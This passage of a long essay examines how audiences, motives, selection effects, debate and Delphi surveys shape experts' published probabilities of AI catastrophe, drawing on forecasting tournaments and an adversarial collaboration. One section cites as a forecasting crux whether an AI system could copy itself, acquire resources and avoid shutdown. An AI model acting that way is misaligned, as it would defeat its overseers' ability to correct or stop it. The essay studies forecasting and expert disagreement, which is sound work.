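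Most AI interviews meet few of these conditions. The guest can usually guess what the host or audience believes, and has often given a number before. An expert with a well-known number is likely to treat the question as a challenge to defend it. A closed meeting with officials would come much closer to meeting the conditions if the officials were well informed, had not revealed their own views, and asked how the expert reached the estimate.

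### The shuttle, L'Aquila and the climate

Three well-known cases concern expert judgements about disasters, and people often cite them as evidence that institutions play down danger.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At one meeting he asked three engineers and a manager to write down, without discussion, the chance that an engine failure would stop a shuttle from completing its flight. The engineers' answers ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000.

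NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of at least two losses would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million, so their figure was almost certainly wrong. It is less clear why they gave it. Feynman suggested that NASA may have wanted to reassure the government and protect its funding, or that managers may have sincerely believed the figure because of poor communication with their engineers. Only the first explanation would be an audience effect. The engineers were probably too optimistic as well, since NASA later estimated that the earliest flights had a risk of roughly 1 in 10.

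By March 2009, months of small tremors had frightened residents of L'Aquila, Italy, and a local technician was predicting a large earthquake. Officials called a group of scientists to a meeting there on 31 March. The day before, the head of Italy's civil protection agency had described the meeting in a telephone call as a media operation to reassure the public. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out. The agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

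The call shows that officials planned the meeting with an audience in mind, and the public message was more reassuring than the minutes. This doesn't mean that the scientists lowered their own estimates. Most swarms of small tremors end without a large earthquake, so "unlikely" may have been correct even though the earthquake happened. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced his sentence, but the trial had already given other seismologists a reason to err toward overstating the risk.

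Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to underpredict because their profession values restraint and they fear accusations of alarmism. Sea level, for instance, had risen near the top of the range that earlier reports projected. The UN climate panel's 2007 report also left possible faster ice flow out of its main sea-level range because scientists could not yet estimate it well.

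These examples show that some projections were too low, but Brysse and colleagues chose them, and temperature projections had done better. It can also be good scientific practice to leave out a process that nobody can yet estimate, and to say so. Brysse and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they had no record of climate scientists privately expecting more than they published. None of the three cases includes both a private and a public probability from one person for the same event.

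### What AI speakers might gain

Hinton's two numbers come close to such a pair, but he gave both in public. For nearly everyone else who speaks about AI risk, there is only the public number and guesses about motives. The table lists motives that a person in each position could have, but it is not evidence that any particular speaker has them.

| Speaker | Reasons to give a higher number | Reasons to give a lower number |
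|---|---|---|
| Company head | Makes the product seem powerful; supports rules that may burden rivals; avoids later blame for silence | Reassures customers and investors; avoids the question of why the company continues |
| Member of staff | Supports worried colleagues; makes safety work seem more important | Protects a job and the value of shares; avoids embarrassing the employer |
| Person resigning | Justifies the decision to leave; attracts attention | May want another job in the industry; may still own shares |
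| Campaigner | Brings publicity, donations and political support | Avoids sounding hopeless or unhinged |
| Sceptic | Sounds open-minded by admitting some risk | Stands out from worried colleagues; gives opponents nothing to quote |

Real speakers can have several of these motives at once, so *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and bias in a single model. Every row has entries in both columns, so knowing someone's job isn't enough to predict whether their number is off, or in which direction.

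Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito could not tell whether the forecasters did this deliberately. A similar lean among AI experts could be sincere, but its direction is hard to predict because a company that sells AI might benefit from either fear or calm.

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks the people on its list who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI. It describes the mark as "an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty". That seems the right way to use such information. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but readers can't work out from it how many percentage points to add or subtract.

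Staff have tried to answer suspicions about their motives. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were scared, not doing clever marketing. Zeteo asked whether he would really give them up once the company's planned share sale brought in billions. His offer can't settle the matter, because he could make it without giving anything up.

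Costly actions are better evidence of what an expert believes than public statements are. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI, but it is compatible with almost any substantial probability of catastrophe, so it can't confirm the 70% he had given in public.

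Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and wrote in September that Coxon was right about what many researchers believed. Having left, he no longer had to protect the company, but like anyone who leaves, he might have wanted his decision to look justified.

Campaigners don't always want the number to be high. The website If Anyone Builds It objects to single p(doom) figures as defeatist. Someone may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If listeners assume the first reason, a high number could discourage the action that campaigners want.

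Critics can also affect whether experts give a number. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is based on expertise and data. He accepted that AI poses serious risks but wanted experts to describe them without made-up probabilities. An expert who expects this criticism may describe the risk in words instead, which removes a number from the public record even though the expert's view hasn't changed.

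Gold also pointed out that Hubinger had graduated only in 2019, but youth is weak evidence of the likely direction of bias. In the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review, older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus than younger ones, though one theory predicts the opposite.

### P(doom) as a sign of membership

Some critics of p(doom) think it works mainly as a social signal. They argue that giving a number shows that someone belongs to a group that takes AI risk seriously, and that the exact figure matters much less. The website If Anyone Builds It describes people in Silicon Valley trading their numbers at parties like baseball cards. It warns that people who do this stop noticing what the numbers mean, since even 5% would be an emergency.

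If a number is a signal, a given group will find some values more acceptable than others. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote in 2023 that people who put the risk below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". He may have been right on the evidence, but a newcomer who wanted his respect would also have learned which answers to avoid. Sceptics can signal too, by answering "zero", which is hard to defend as a probability for an unprecedented technology but makes clear which side the speaker is on.

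The signalling account is easy to overuse because any number can seem to confirm it. A worried person at a safety laboratory gives a high figure both to fit in and because they believe it, and that belief may be why they work there. To support the account, researchers would have to find estimates that change with the audience while the evidence stays the same. For example, someone might say 40% at a safety workshop and 10% for the same event at a machine-learning conference the following week.

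Signing a joint statement is another way to show concern, and for many people an easier one. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, first published in 2023, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its introduction says that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement aims to overcome this. Hundreds of researchers signed, so each could point to others who shared the concern, much as people in Asch's experiment found it easier to resist the group when they had an ally. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

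### Who ends up on a public list

A list of public estimates could mislead even if everyone on it answered honestly, because it includes only people who were willing to give a number and whom someone thought worth quoting.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 researchers think the risk is 2% and the other 100 think it is 30%, so the average is 4.8%. Worried researchers have more reason to speak, so 20 of the 100 give a public number, but only nine of the 900 do. The average of those 29 public numbers is 21%, more than four times the average for all 1,000. If worried researchers instead kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, the public average could be too low.

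Existing lists show this kind of selection. Every researcher whom If Anyone Builds It quotes on its page of expert opinion had signed the statement on extinction risk, so people who thought the statement was wrong could not appear there. A broader online list of about 40 people includes sceptics, but also technology journalists, a live streamer and a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Its median, using the midpoint of any range, is a little over 17%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. The difference could come from who is on the list, when they spoke, or what they meant by "doom".

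A longer list has the same problem if the compilers find the extra people in the same way. It would help if compilers published how many people they asked and how many declined. Those who collect quotations from interviews and social media usually can't do this, because they never asked anyone.

### Named statements and anonymous surveys

Comparing named statements with anonymous surveys may not clearly show how an audience changes the numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Hubinger publicly put the risk of extinction above 10%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Surveys that report answers without names show more division. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that 77% agreed that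 technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The 2026 survey that Sandle covered found majority support for slowing or stopping frontier development.

We can't tell from these results how being named affects the answers experts give. The two surveys' published findings concern attitudes and policies, whereas Hubinger and Nanda gave probabilities. Someone who thinks a 10% risk deserves urgent attention could still agree that the risk is overstated if they think the usual claim is 90%. The dates also differ, and researchers who answered in 2025 had not seen the models of 2026.

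Named statements also come disproportionately from people who work on safety, whereas two-thirds of respondents to the 2025 survey were academics and only about 9% were safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the academics 3.27 and the industry staff 3.57. Named statements would therefore probably sound more worried than the survey answers even if being named did not change what people said. Surveys have a selection problem too, since people choose whether to respond, and about 90% of the 1,090 people sent this one did not.

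An audience may influence even an expert's anonymous answers. The economic survey that Gemmi and Valchev studied is anonymous, but its respondents also give forecasts under their own names elsewhere. Gemmi and Valchev found that respondents submit the same numbers to both for convenience. An AI expert known for saying 20% may also enter 20% on an anonymous form. If her named and anonymous answers match, she may have been honest both times, or she may have copied an old public answer.

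An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would recruit AI experts who agree in advance to answer either by name or anonymously, since people who dislike publicity might otherwise drop out of the named group. They would then assign the experts to the two groups at random and ask about a precisely defined catastrophe for which none of them had given a public number. They could also divide the named group, telling some experts that their answers would go to colleagues, others to their employer and others to a newspaper. If the newspaper group gave higher numbers than the anonymous group and the employer group gave lower ones, a single correction for "speaking in public" would be wrong for both.

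## What debate does to estimates of AI risk

An interviewer, an employer or an earlier speaker can change an expert's stated probability of AI catastrophe without giving her any reason to think differently about AI. Debate is supposed to change estimates through argument, but people tend to state their estimates while arguing for them, so most debates change estimates through deference and conformity as well as persuasion.

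One way to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of who delivers them is to keep the arguments fixed and change who appears to deliver them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* did this with lay people who believed conspiracy theories. In earlier experiments, these beliefs weakened after a conversation with an AI system that offered evidence tailored to each person, but perhaps people only listened because the machine seemed politically neutral. The conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human, so the evidence itself probably caused much of the effect. Nobody seems to have run the same test on AI experts' estimates of extinction risk.

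### How discussion can push a group further out

Exchanging reasons can also make a group's judgement worse. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. In a 1969 study by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students mostly liked Charles de Gaulle and disliked Americans, and group discussion strengthened both attitudes.

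Psychologists mainly use conformity and persuasion to explain why discussion tends to push a group further toward the side it already leans to. People may want to hold the admired view a little more strongly than others in the group, so they shift once they learn where the others stand. Or they may hear new arguments, most of which favour the group's existing side. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments, mostly on lay people, found support for both explanations and a larger effect for arguments.

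In the second explanation, researchers change their estimates because they hear new arguments, not because of vanity or fear of disapproval. Suppose five researchers would each put the risk at 10% before hearing any arguments. Each knows three arguments for a high risk and one against, all different from the others', and each argument multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2. Alone, each researcher arrives at about 14%. Together they have 15 arguments for and five against, which bring them to 41%. That inference is sound if the 20 arguments are independent and a fair sample of those that exist, but not if the five joined the group because they had already met the worrying arguments. A group of sceptics who started from the same 10%, but each knew three arguments against a high risk and one for, could reach 2% by the same method.

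An obvious remedy is to make the two groups talk to each other, which researchers have now tried twice.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations good enough to change other people's views in the right direction.

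Participants went through four stages. They first gave probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions about the distant future, the organisers also paid people for predicting other participants' answers.

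Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the final medians on AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

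The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030 and about eight times as high by 2100. The experts were not more pessimistic about every risk, since the two groups had nearly identical medians for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record provides past events to count.

In the private first stage of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gave these figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). After four months of argument, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The ratio fell much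 less, from 12 to eight, and Karger said there wasn't much convergence.

All of the narrowing came from the experts. If each group had given the other's median equal weight to its own, both would have ended at 3.25%. The experts finished close to that, while the superforecasters moved slightly further away. Karger warned against making much of the change, which could be read as experts listening and superforecasters polarising. The difference was statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, which they weren't after months of discussion. Growing public attention to AI safety could also have reassured the experts during those months.

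Whether both groups polarised depends on where one puts the neutral point. If it is the midpoint between the two groups, the superforecasters polarised, because they started below it and moved lower, but the experts did not, because they started above it and moved towards it. If it is even odds, both groups polarised, because both started below 50% and moved lower. The experiments on attitudes had a natural neutral point between liking and disliking, but there is no neutral probability of extinction that everyone would accept.

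### Why so few people moved

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, described experts who based their forecasts on the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Superforecasters refused to defer to those estimates, replying that they were one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all, and the discussion made no further progress. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the second person revised their forecast.

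In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the result puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, meaning people who revise their probabilities by the rules of probability theory. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the later any embarrassing correction would come. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

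The second finding is awkward for the worried participants, though it doesn't show that their own forecasts were wrong. Karger gave an innocent explanation for the first in the interview. If AI's abilities are growing exponentially, the early part of the curve looks almost flat, so people who expect very different futures will make similar forecasts for the next two years. Aumann's result also assumes a shared starting point, which the two groups may never have had.

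Several participants posted more mundane explanations under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Another could not remember ever changing their mind in a slow written thread and had kept wanting to set up calls. A third had spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the question. They never felt connected to anyone on their team, which was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

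The people who stayed to the end were also an unusual group. According to a reader of the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A median can fall when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind, so dropout may account for part of the experts' apparent shift. The same reader thought that an expert willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world was probably more open to strange ideas than most, which might also raise their estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% is the median of the AI experts who joined and stayed, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the view of AI experts in general.

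### Whose forecasts proved better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, but these did little to show which group to trust on extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

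On AI the experts did better. Both groups expected slower progress than actually occurred, and the superforecasters were further off:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

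The experts gave each of these four outcomes between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the outcomes were independent tests, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they were closer to a single test of whether AI would improve quickly, since someone who got that right would have done well on all four.

A reader can trust the experts on the speed of AI progress without adopting their figure for extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or something comparably transformative, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. These medians cover only the people who answered the later survey, so they differ slightly from those above. Most of the disagreement remained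 when both groups assumed the same rapid progress. The superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks is a reason to raise their estimate, perhaps by a factor of four, but not to the experts' level.

The institute also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their views of the long-run risks. There is therefore no good reason so far to dismiss either group, and a decision that depends on whether the risk is 0.4% or 3% has to allow for both. The next batch of answers is due in 2030.

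### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

When the institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, critics reasonably complained that participants had dozens of questions to answer and that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. The institute had already run a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the project's results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

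The sceptical side consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

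Over eight weeks, each participant had a video call every fortnight with someone from the other side. The organisers asked them to summarise each other's views and then suggest questions whose answers might change their estimates. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three group sessions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

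| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose and their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group. Five raised their estimates for reasons other than a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics ended almost where they had started, although they had done most of the reading and it came from the other side.

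Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the reasons they gave suggest that the sceptics had little influence. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition, which reflects a change in classification more than in worry. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason. The project had no comparison group that only answered twice, eight weeks apart, so we can't tell how much the project itself contributed to the changes.

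Both sides could describe each other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why their views shifted so little. Small shifts are also common when scholars work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that their beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

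### What they disagreed about

The organisers had hoped to find cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's, which was 22.7 percentage points, by about 1.2 points.

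The sceptics said that such an alarming discovery would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. The concerned participants thought a positive finding much more plausible, and several years without one would reassure them. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that there may be no single question that would settle a disagreement this large, because if there were, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

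The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed on more than their p(doom) estimates suggest. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned participants 40%. A good part of their disagreement about p(doom) by 2100 is therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

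The two groups also still differed in outlook. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both precedents are sensible, but eight weeks of discussion did not establish which one AI will resemble.

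For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers had changed their minds, which bears directly on conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly informational influence, since trusted peers would presumably have changed their minds because of surprising evidence. But they say it could also be normative influence, and they leave the question for later work.

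### An evening at Harvard

The March 2026 survey by Kestin and Soares appears to contradict all this, because many people changed their estimates in a single evening. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the anonymous survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

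| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk was one-sided. Kestin raised objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would. But Soares had the last word on them, and nobody on stage defended a low estimate. The audience had also chosen to hear him. Soares is an author of the study too, so readers may want to see the result repeated by someone with less at stake, though his involvement doesn't make the counts wrong.

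The study had no control group either. People may revise an answer just because someone asks them twice, or because they sense which answer the organisers hope for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous polling reduces this pressure without removing it. They see it as a sign of real learning that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But the Zurich students who saw one another's guesses also became more confident, and their group's answers did not improve. A stronger design would randomly pick half the audience to take the second survey before the talk, or to hear a sceptic instead.

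The most quoted result, that none of the experts moved up, rests on ten people who, after the event, called themselves experts. If experts were as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. The steady decline across all four groups is better evidence that familiarity makes people harder to persuade.

### Did the experts conform earlier?

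Experts barely change their estimates in debate, and in one respect this is evidence against the idea that their estimates follow those of the people around them. The tournament's superforecasters spent months looking at much higher numbers from people who knew more about AI. If anchoring had been as strong among them as among the estate agents, a superforecaster who started at 0.5% and repeatedly saw the experts' 6% would have ended at 2.7%. Their median instead fell to 0.38%, which does not fit strong anchoring on whatever figure is in view.

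Experts' tendency to keep their estimates in debate is weaker evidence against conformity, because conformity is a pull towards one's own group. An expert who keeps her estimate when a sceptic challenges it may be conforming to her friends' views. In Asch's experiments, the pressure came from the group a participant sat with, not from a rival team. Most teammates in the tournament were known only by username, so their approval mattered little, and participants in both projects knew before they began that the other side disagreed with them.

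An expert's view may also have formed socially, years before any debate. She may have first heard about AI risk from people she admired, taken a job among them and settled on a number close to theirs. After that, debate would not shift her estimate much. The experts' ties to effective altruism make this plausible for some of them, and superforecasters have their own community and habits of thought. The Harvard newcomers' estimates changed most when they first heard the case at length, which is consistent with this explanation. But they heard arguments as well as a conclusion, so the arguments may have moved them.

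Conformity can explain almost any result, because experts who don't change their estimates could have conformed earlier. The explanation is useful only if it predicts something we wouldn't expect from experts who had reached their estimates through honest reasoning. It implies, for example, that if two newcomers with similar views join different research groups but read the same papers, each will drift towards the estimate their group favours. Fellowship programmes that place newcomers with mentors could test this by recording the newcomers' private estimates before the placement and a year later, ideally with some placements assigned at random.

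The tournament's raw forecasts are public and may already allow a smaller test. In the second stage, participants discussed the questions in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. If forecasts converged more within teams than between them, teammates were influencing one another, even though the overall medians hardly changed.

### When discussion makes forecasts better

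Experts can still benefit from talking to each other. Barbara Mellers and colleagues published the best evidence for this in 2014, from a two-year tournament on world politics sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone, to forecast alone after seeing how others had answered, or to work in teams that shared information and debated their reasons. The teams were the most accurate, and seeing other people's forecasts helped less than hearing the reasons behind them.

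Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found something similar in 2018 with 5,180 members of the public at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, talked briefly and agreed on an answer. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups, or 20 people, gave a better estimate than averaging the whole crowd's first answers.

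This fits the principle that averaging can cancel independent errors but not shared ones. Discussion in a group of five can expose a silly guess or bring out the one person who knows something. Because the groups did not hear each other, one group's mistake did not spread to the rest, and the average could still cancel it. If all 5,180 people had listened to a single debate on stage, they might all have made the same mistake.

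The volunteers in Mellers's tournament found out within months whether they had been right, so a team could learn whose reasons deserved attention. In Buenos Aires, someone at the table might remember a fact about the tower. A team of AI experts discussing extinction by 2100 gets no such correction, and persuasive members may gain influence whether or not they are accurate. Groups of AI experts are also hard to separate because they read the same forums and papers. Organisers could still keep groups apart while they deliberate, and could collect each member's private estimate beforehand so that readers can see how far the discussion moved the result.

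## Delphi as a way to share reasons without names

Experts who argue face to face learn one another's reasons, but they also learn who holds which view. Delphi is a survey in rounds, designed to share the reasons without the names. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Delphi is one of the oldest methods for limiting social pressure on expert estimates. In late 2025, a research team used it to question 272 experts about the risks of AI.

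### Seven experts and the atomic bomb

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. They wanted to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Each expert had to name the smallest number of Hiroshima-sized bombs that would give an even chance of cutting two years' munitions output to a quarter of its normal level.

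The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a factor of 100, and their last from 167 to 360, a factor of about two. RAND kept the report secret for ten years.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, used the term "controlled opinion feedback" for the information they gave experts between questionnaires. In this first trial, the feedback was mostly facts and considerations. If one expert asked for statistics on steel mills, or mentioned that power companies could reroute electricity, Dalkey and Helmer told the others, but they tried to conceal each expert's conclusions. Later RAND studies also shared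 the group's numerical estimates, as most Delphi surveys now do.

Nobody ever found out how many bombs it would have taken, so the narrow final range is evidence of agreement among the seven experts but not of their accuracy. A Delphi survey on human extinction would have the same problem.

### What happens in a round

A typical survey on extinction from AI by 2050 would go like this:

1. Each expert privately gives a probability and writes down the main reasons for it.
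2. The organisers calculate the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and remove the names from the reasons.
3. Each expert reads the summary and the reasons, usually next to their own previous answer.
4. Each expert answers again, and may keep the old number.

The organisers repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. They then publish a statistical summary, so the experts never have to negotiate a joint statement.

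In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey wanted to reduce three problems with committees: dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform. Each feature of the method reduces some distortions but not others.

| Feature | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Deference to famous colleagues; fear of their disapproval | The pull of a visible majority; concern about what the organisers think |
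| Repetition | Commitment to a first answer given in public | The pull of one's own first answer; fatigue and dropout |
| Controlled feedback | Dominance by whoever talks first or most | The organisers' choice of what to show; the group's median as a new anchor |
| Statistical summary | Pressure to agree on one number | Errors that the whole panel shares |

Anonymity is also incomplete, because an expert's reasons can reveal their profession, their employer or a favourite argument that others in a small field recognise.

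The private first answer is protected only from the influence of other participants' estimates. An expert who has read about Hubinger's "more than 10%" can still be influenced by that number.

Some versions of Delphi add to the pressure to conform. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure with four questionnaires in which experts whose estimates fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider them. If the middle half runs from 5% to 20%, Lena has to justify her 30% in writing, but a colleague at 10% does not. A busy expert can avoid this work by moving to 20%. The organisers could remove the incentive by asking everyone for reasons.

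### How a median can produce agreement without information

A small calculation shows what happens if the median acts only as an anchor. Seven experts start at 1%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The organisers tell them just that the median is 8%, and each expert then moves their estimate 40% of the way towards it, which is about how strongly the estate agents were anchored.

| | First round | Second round |
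|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer | 1% | 3.8% |
| Median | 8% | 8% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Highest answer | 60% | 39.2% |

The range has shrunk by 40%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The median hasn't changed, because people who move towards it never cross it. The mean has fallen, because the two highest answers were furthest from the median and moved the most. Moving towards the median may therefore do little harm to the median itself, but it makes the panel look more certain than it is and distorts the mean whenever the answers are lopsided.

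The median estimate can improve only if at least one expert moves from one side of it to the other. Seeing the median alone gives experts no reason to do that, but a good argument might.

### Is Delphi more accurate than the alternatives?

Dalkey tested the method by asking students factual questions of the kind found in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

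David Gustafson and colleagues got a much worse result in 1973. Their task was closer to estimating P(doom) because it involved likelihoods. Participants judged, for example, whether a person 68 inches tall was more likely to be a man or a woman, and how many times more likely. Some answered alone, and some talked before answering. A third group answered, silently looked at one another's written estimates, and answered again, which is a bare form of Delphi. The rest answered alone, talked, and then answered alone again.

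That last procedure is the core of the nominal group technique, in which people meet in one room but write down their own answers before any discussion and settle the result by private votes or estimates. The nominal groups were the most accurate and the Delphi groups the least, behind even the people who had worked alone. But the Delphi groups had exchanged numbers without reasons, so the experiment is a better test of numerical feedback than of Delphi as Dalkey and Helmer first ran it.

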